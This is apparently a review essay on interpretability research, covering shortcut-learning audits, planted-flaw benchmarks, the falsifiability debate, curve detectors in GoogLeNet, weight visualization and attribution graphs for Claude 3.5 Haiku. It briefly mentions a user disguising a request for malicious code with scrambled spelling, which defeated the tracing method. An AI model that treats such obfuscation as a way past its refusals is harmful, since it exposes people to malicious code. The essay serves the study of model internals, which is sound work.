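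In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) apply a similar approach to sound. Their system extracts the moments that explain a classifier's decisions, describes them in words and lists the recurring concepts, so that a person can look for ones that shouldn't matter. They tested it on recordings with a misleading correlation and on recordings without one, which can reveal false alarms.

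The human part of such an audit can be hard to test fairly. In a user study for *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), people marked misleading concepts in two classifiers designed to show the concepts they use. The instructions explained that such classifiers pick up false cues, such as snow behind wolves, and for one classifier the researchers had added suspicious concepts to its list of concepts. Participants therefore knew what kind of fault to look for, as in the border experiment with CRP.

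Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, used an agent built on a language model in place of a human investigator. The agent proposes a cue that the classifier may rely on, generates or edits images to test it, and checks the classifier's scores. It then predicts which new images will score high or low, and starts again if the predictions fail. The benchmark contains 130 recognition systems with planted preferences, such as a bird detector that responds less strongly when there is no beach.

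The agent's conclusions predicted the systems' behaviour better than descriptions based only on the systems' highest-scoring images, and better than the conclusions of a similar agent that did not check its work. When the planted preference was strong, a second language model that compared the conclusions with the true answer chose the new agent's about 60% of the time. The agent found both cues in 80% of cases in five systems that required the two together, but in only 20% in five systems where either cue was enough, probably because it stopped after finding one.

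In this benchmark, a second model creates each preference by lowering the detector's score, so there is no single trained network to search for a neuron that represents the preference. The benchmark therefore tests experiments on inputs and outputs, and can't show whether a view of hidden layers would help. Li and colleagues also applied the agent to existing networks. For instance, it found that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognize teachers, and that a detector trained for driving relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. They confirmed these findings on generated images, which may differ from what a car's camera records.

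### Expert investigation and recognition of a known flaw

The CoinRun project shows what experts can do with an interface. Hilton and colleagues had designed both the network and the display, and they could follow up any suspicion and edit the weights to test it. This let them support a mechanism with measurements, but they chose which failures to describe, and no second team looked for the same faults without the interface. It is uncertain how much the display helped them diagnose the failure in which a buzzsaw disappears behind an enemy, since this is visible in an ordinary recording of the game. The interface contributed more clearly to the edits, because the team had to know which direction to remove.

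The planted-flaw survey, by contrast, used 1,000 people with no stake in the tools, and every question had a known answer. But participants performed only the last step of an investigation. The researchers had already chosen the affected class from 1,000 classes, and the trigger was always among the eight options. If some people knew the answer and the rest guessed at random, a score of 49% means about 42% knew it. Casper and colleagues add that networks learn planted associations unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find.

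Every class in the survey also had a flaw, so the survey could not measure false alarms. If only one class in 1,000 were flawed, a user who always caught it but wrongly suspected 5% of the others would have about 51 classes to check. In ordinary use, the time needed to check them could matter more than the recognition score.

The survey may underestimate the tools, though, because participants could not test their guesses as a developer can. For example, a participant who thought a blurry shape might be a fork could not paste a fork into a photograph and look at the label. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that repeated testing of this kind makes conclusions more accurate. In a trial closer to ordinary use, researchers would give developers unfamiliar networks, some flawed and some sound. All the developers could run any test they liked, but only half of them would have the display.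 The researchers would then count the faults found, the false alarms and the hours spent.

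## From displays of activations to tests of mechanisms

Hilton and colleagues tested their explanation of a CoinRun agent by removing its buzzsaw feature. If the agent had kept avoiding buzzsaws, their explanation would have been wrong. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that interpretability researchers too rarely risk being proved wrong in this way. In their view, researchers treated persuasive pictures as evidence, often without stating a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. The work they criticized includes publications by Olah and colleagues from 2017, 2018 and 2020.

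### Why a convincing picture is weak evidence

Leavitt and Morcos begin by using the bell curve to show how intuition can fail in many dimensions. In one or two dimensions, points drawn from a bell curve cluster around the centre. In 528 dimensions, one for each channel of mixed4d, almost all of them lie in a thin shell about 23 standard deviations (the square root of 528) from the centre.

An example from Ferenc Huszár shows how feature visualization can mislead. Suppose a neuron responds to random noise, which looks like television static. Optimization may produce a plain grey square, because grey is the average of all the noise images. A viewer would conclude that the neuron detects blank surfaces.

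Even an accurate picture of a neuron doesn't show that the neuron matters to the network. Morcos and others studied class selectivity, which measures how much a neuron's response varies from one class to another. They found that highly selective neurons were no more important to a network than neurons with no clear meaning. A second group confirmed this when switching off one neuron at a time, but found selectivity mildly helpful when switching off many together. Neither result shows whether a network needs to learn selective neurons, so Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. These networks largely didn't need selectivity, and some performed better with the penalty.

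This is a good reason not to assume that a neuron with a clear label is important. It is weaker evidence against the importance of the detectors in the 2018 displays, because a neuron that detects curves or eyes responds to photographs of many classes and so may have low class selectivity.

Their other main case is saliency maps, for which they draw partly on the randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues. They add that edges stand out to people anyway, so a map that follows edges will look right whether or not it describes the network.

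To show what they want instead, Leavitt and Morcos take one vague claim and strengthen it step by step.

| Strength | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Very weak | Neurons that select for features are the foundation of how networks function |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, such neurons should exist |
| Average | If the best accuracy requires selectivity, removing such neurons should lower accuracy |
| Strong | Removing neurons that select for curves should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity; if the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a direction that represents curves should lower it further |

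No result could disprove the first version, because "foundation" has no definite meaning. A result could disprove the second, but we learn little from finding a few selective neurons unless we had a reason to expect none. The third predicts the result of an intervention. The fourth also predicts where the effect will appear and how large it will be, and it includes a rival explanation that the same kind of experiment could support.

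Leavitt and Morcos accept that researchers can use intuition and visualizations to form hypotheses, which other methods then test. But they ask researchers to show how typical a striking example is, to measure effects instead of inspecting pictures, and to run controlled experiments with the people an explanation is meant to help.

### Seven arguments about curve detectors

*Zoom In* came out in March 2020, seven months before Leavitt and Morcos's paper, but it answers much of that paper's criticism. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that statements about a whole network are very hard to test. They proposed studying circuits, which are small sets of features and the weights that connect them. A claim about a circuit can be proved wrong, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights.

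*Distill* published a series of short articles in this style, which it described as early exploratory research, and invited critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields. Most of the articles were about GoogLeNet, which has around 10,000 neurons if each channel counts as one, few enough for a group to go through them all.

The two sides do disagree about qualitative evidence. Leavitt and Morcos warn that a hypothesis may be impossible to refute if nobody can quantify it. *Zoom In* points to the discovery of cells, which changed biology even though Robert Hooke reported it in drawings. One can accept both arguments, because Leavitt and Morcos allow that finding something is informative when there was strong evidence against its existence. According to Olah and colleagues, many people in 2020 believed that image classifiers recognize only texture. A single well-documented shape detector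 would have been informative to them.

The best-documented case is a family of channels in mixed3b that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each channel responds to one orientation. *Zoom In* gives seven arguments that these channels are curve detectors.

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Feature visualization | The synthesized pictures show curves |
| Photographs | Strong activations come from curves in the expected orientation, moderate ones from less perfect or slightly turned curves |
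| Synthetic images | The channels respond only near their own orientation, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners |
| Rotation | As a photograph turns, one channel gradually stops responding and the next in the family starts |
| Incoming weights | The weights from earlier layers amount to a method for detecting curves |
| Outgoing connections | Later detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use these channels as expected |
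| Reconstruction | Weights set by hand produce channels that behave much like the originals |

The argument from incoming weights goes furthest beyond the 2018 displays. An earlier layer contains cruder curve detectors. A 5-by-5 table of weights, one for each relative position, connects each of these to each later curve detector. If the two detectors prefer the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve in the table, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. The weights along the curve are negative if the detectors prefer opposite orientations.

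The later channel therefore adds up evidence that small pieces of curve lie along the right path. In an invented example, five positions on the path each have a weight of 1, and the channel's offset is −2. If the early detector has activation 1 at all five positions, the later channel outputs max(0, 5 − 2) = 3. If a straight line produces that activation at only two of them, the output is max(0, 2 − 2) = 0. This would explain the weak response to straight lines.

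Two longer articles tested the account further. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) report that the channels respond to curves of many sizes, largely regardless of colour, brightness and texture. They also classified photographs at different levels of activation and concluded that any second function would have to be rare. Using a range of levels avoids a weakness of the experiments with human participants, which mostly used photographs from the extremes of activation.

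In the reconstruction described in *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), the researchers used what they had learned to write the weights of a small network by hand, then compared its curve detectors with GoogLeNet's on synthetic curves. The responses were similar across a range of radii and orientations. Someone who had misunderstood the algorithm would find it hard to write weights that worked, so this is probably the most demanding of the seven arguments. But synthetic curves may not reveal every detail of GoogLeNet's detectors, and *Zoom In* notes many small incoming weights whose role is unknown.

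None of the seven arguments involves removing the curve detectors and measuring accuracy on round objects, the test that Leavitt and Morcos's strong hypothesis requires. The arguments establish what the channels detect, and how, more firmly than how much the network depends on them. *Zoom In* also says that the family covers the full range of orientations, a claim specific enough for later work to correct. That work found gaps, some of which Gorton filled with features from sparse autoencoders.

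Curves are also a favourable feature to study. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) notes that curves are a natural feature for a vision system, and that researchers had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals. Higher layers are harder to study, largely because of polysemantic neurons. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that no one can examine separately.

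### From activations to weights

Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, explain the techniques behind these articles. They say that *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had already explored many of them for activations, and they show how to apply similar ideas to weights. What this gains is generality. When one channel feeds another directly, its contribution for a given photograph is

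contribution = activation × weight

A detector's contribution is its activation multiplied by the weight of its connection, and only the activation depends on the photograph. Suppose the weight from a wheel detector to a car detector is 0.5, and the wheel detector's activation is 8 on a photograph of a bus and 0 on one of a cat. The contribution is 4 for the bus and 0 for the cat, so a 2018 display would reveal the connection only to someone who tried the bus. The weight reveals the connection without any photograph, but it doesn't show whether the connection played any part in a particular decision.

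A reader can't interpret a table of weights without knowing what the channels detect. Voss and colleagues compare the problem to reading a program in machine code, which requires first working out what each stored value represents. Feature visualizations act as automatic names for the channels, so Voss and colleagues put a picture of each channel next to its weights, much as the semantic dictionary did with activations.

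They also adapt the activation grid to show a filter's weights. At each spatial position, a filter has one weight for every input channel, and these weights form a vector. Making an image that strongly activates this combination of channels shows what the filter responds to at that position. For a car detector, the pictures show windows above wheels, which fits OpenAI's account of such a detector but doesn't test it by intervention. As in the original grid, one picture can't adequately represent a position where the filter responds to several unrelated things.

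The neuron groups also have a counterpart in the factorized weights of six high-low frequency detectors. The factorization produced one component for fine detail and another for smooth areas. Much of the difference between the six detectors is in how they arrange these two components in space.

Voss and colleagues connect channels more than one layer apart by multiplying the weights along the way and ignoring the thresholds, which gives "expanded weights". This can make a pattern simpler. For example, channel 208 of mixed3b draws on several detectors that contrast colour with black and white. Its expanded weights, one layer further back, show that together these detectors respond to an absence of colour in the centre.

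Ignoring the thresholds can also hide a connection altogether. GoogLeNet has boundary detectors that respond to a change from fine detail to smoothness in either direction. A simple version, with a for the detail on the left and b for the detail on the right, is

f = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

With a = 5 and b = 1, f is 4. Without the thresholds, the formula becomes (a − b) + (b − a), which is always 0, so fine detail appears to have no influence in the expanded weights. Voss and colleagues mention calculating the gradient for a particular example as one remedy. That works, but the resulting description no longer holds for every photograph.

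The researchers usually examined only the largest weights, because each channel has a long tail of small ones. They did not know how much of the explanation depends on those small weights.

### Attribution graphs in language models

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), published in March 2025 by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, including Olah and Carter, presents a method for tracing how a language model arrives at a particular word. It calls the result an attribution graph. The paper relates its method to the earlier work on circuits and doesn't mention the 2018 interfaces in its account of related research. The table therefore compares the methods, but the similarities aren't evidence that this one descends directly from the 2018 interfaces.

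| | 2018 displays | *Visualizing Weights* | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Channel, position or group | Channel or direction | Learned feature at one word |
| Description of the unit | Synthesized picture | Synthesized picture | Passages of text that activate it |
| Connection | Activation × gradient | Weight | Activation × weight |
| Grouping | Factorization of activations | Factorization of weights | By hand |
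| Holds for | One photograph | Every photograph | One prompt |

In a model with millions of features, many pairs have large weights between them but are never active together, so the weights have no effect. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant share joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text. Multiplying by the activation, as in the last row, removes most of these connections, because an inactive feature contributes nothing. Ameisen and colleagues would still prefer connections that hold on every input, and they say their graphs fall short of this aim.

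The method begins by replacing the model's neurons, which are often polysemantic. A language model of this type alternates between layers of neurons, which process one token at a time, and attention layers, which move information between tokens. The researchers train a "cross-layer transcoder" to imitate the neurons. At layer ℓ, it reads the same input x as the neurons do and computes a set of features:

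a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_ℓ · x_ℓ)

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The features of this layer and all earlier ones then jointly predict the neurons' output:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} · a_k

Here D_{k→ℓ} contains the weights from the features of layer k to the output of layer ℓ. Training reduces the squared error between the prediction and the true output, and a penalty keeps most features inactive. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which describes a layer's activations, a transcoder approximates the computation that produces them. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

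The imitation is imperfect. In an 18-layer research model, replacing the neurons with the largest transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged on only about half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest cases. So for each prompt they want to study, the researchers add the remaining errors back as fixed terms. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalization steps at their values for that prompt. The result matches the model's output exactly, and every direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is now linear:

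A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

In an invented example, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 adds 2 to a "say Austin" feature, and a "say a capital" feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 adds 1.2. The target's value before its threshold is the sum of all incoming effects. Each weight is the gradient of that value, so this is the 2018 attribution formula applied one step at a time. No threshold is crossed within a step, so the effects avoid the path dependence of the channel scores. But they are exact only for the replacement model, and the original neurons may reach the same output in another way.

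Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. To find the important ones, the program measures the influence of each feature over paths of every length:

B = M + M² + M³ + …

M contains the sizes of the direct effects, scaled so that the effects on each feature add up to 1. Removing features with little influence on the output typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the explained part of the behaviour by only about 20%.

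Researchers then read the passages that activate each remaining feature, label it, and combine similar features into "supernodes". For example, several features may respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter matters for an acronym. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method they tried produced all the groups they needed. Supernodes depend on the researcher's judgement of what matters for the prompt, while the neuron groups of 2018 came from a fixed calculation.

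### Testing a graph by intervention

Because a graph describes the replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues use it to form hypotheses, which they test on the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It could have memorized this answer or first worked out that the state is Texas. The graph showed a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and a shortcut that skipped Texas.

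The researchers chose their labels and groups before measuring the effect of any intervention. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the "say a capital" features hardly changed. They then suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because the hypothesis predicted that answer out of countless possible ones.

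Other predictions were less accurate. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model output 98, as though it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model output 91. The results supported the separation into paths, but not the simple explanation that the model adds the remaining digit to itself.

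The direct effect of one feature on the next is also almost certain to match the graph, because the experiments keep the attention patterns frozen and inject the change through the same weights that define the graph's connections. The effects further downstream are more informative, especially whether the model's answer changes as predicted.

The researchers also have a lot of freedom in how they intervene. Switching features off was often not enough to change the answer, so they set the features to negative values. They typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They think stronger interventions are necessary because their features capture only part of each mechanism. That is plausible, but both choices still make it easier to find an effect.

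More systematic tests gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the replacement model and the original model, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore fairly reliable for nearby effects but less so for effects that pass through many layers.

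### Limits and later assessment

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say their published examples are successes and a biased sample, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Many of the failures involve attention. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that this word came from the earlier "Sally", but not how the model found it, because the attention patterns are frozen. For a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but omits the step in which the model recognized the correct option. Further investigation found features that seem to mark the correct answer, and interventions showed that these play a crucial role.

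The transcoder fails on some prompts. When a user disguised a request for malicious code with scrambled spelling, nearly everything in the graph at those words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, which matters when a model makes up an answer because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features.

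The features themselves have problems. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. A feature labelled "say 'during'" must therefore represent something narrower. When they studied addition, they sometimes thought a feature for 6 + 9 represented any sum ending in 5, because they had judged it by the text that activated it. They noticed the mistake only because they could check the feature on every sum of two numbers below 100. Researchers can't run such an exhaustive check on a feature about harmful requests.

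In May 2025, Anthropic released software for making these graphs on models with public weights. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) presents the release as a way for anyone to build on the research, which also lets outsiders test it.

Lindsey and colleagues defend their case studies much as *Zoom In* defended qualitative research, arguing that discoveries are the best measure of a microscope's value. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) returns to Leavitt and Morcos's standard and finds that causal and mechanistic methods come closer to meeting it, because their hypotheses are more often weakly to moderately falsifiable. But it argues that finding a fault in this way requires a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervention and clear criteria for success or failure, and that current causal methods have structural limits that undermine this.

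Attribution graphs only partly meet these requirements. The units depend on the transcoder, and larger transcoders tend to split a concept into narrower features. The effects of an intervention are fairly predictable over a few layers and much less so over many. Clear criteria would be the easiest to add. Before running an intervention, researchers could write down its strength, the layers and the expected answer, then publish the share of predictions that failed.
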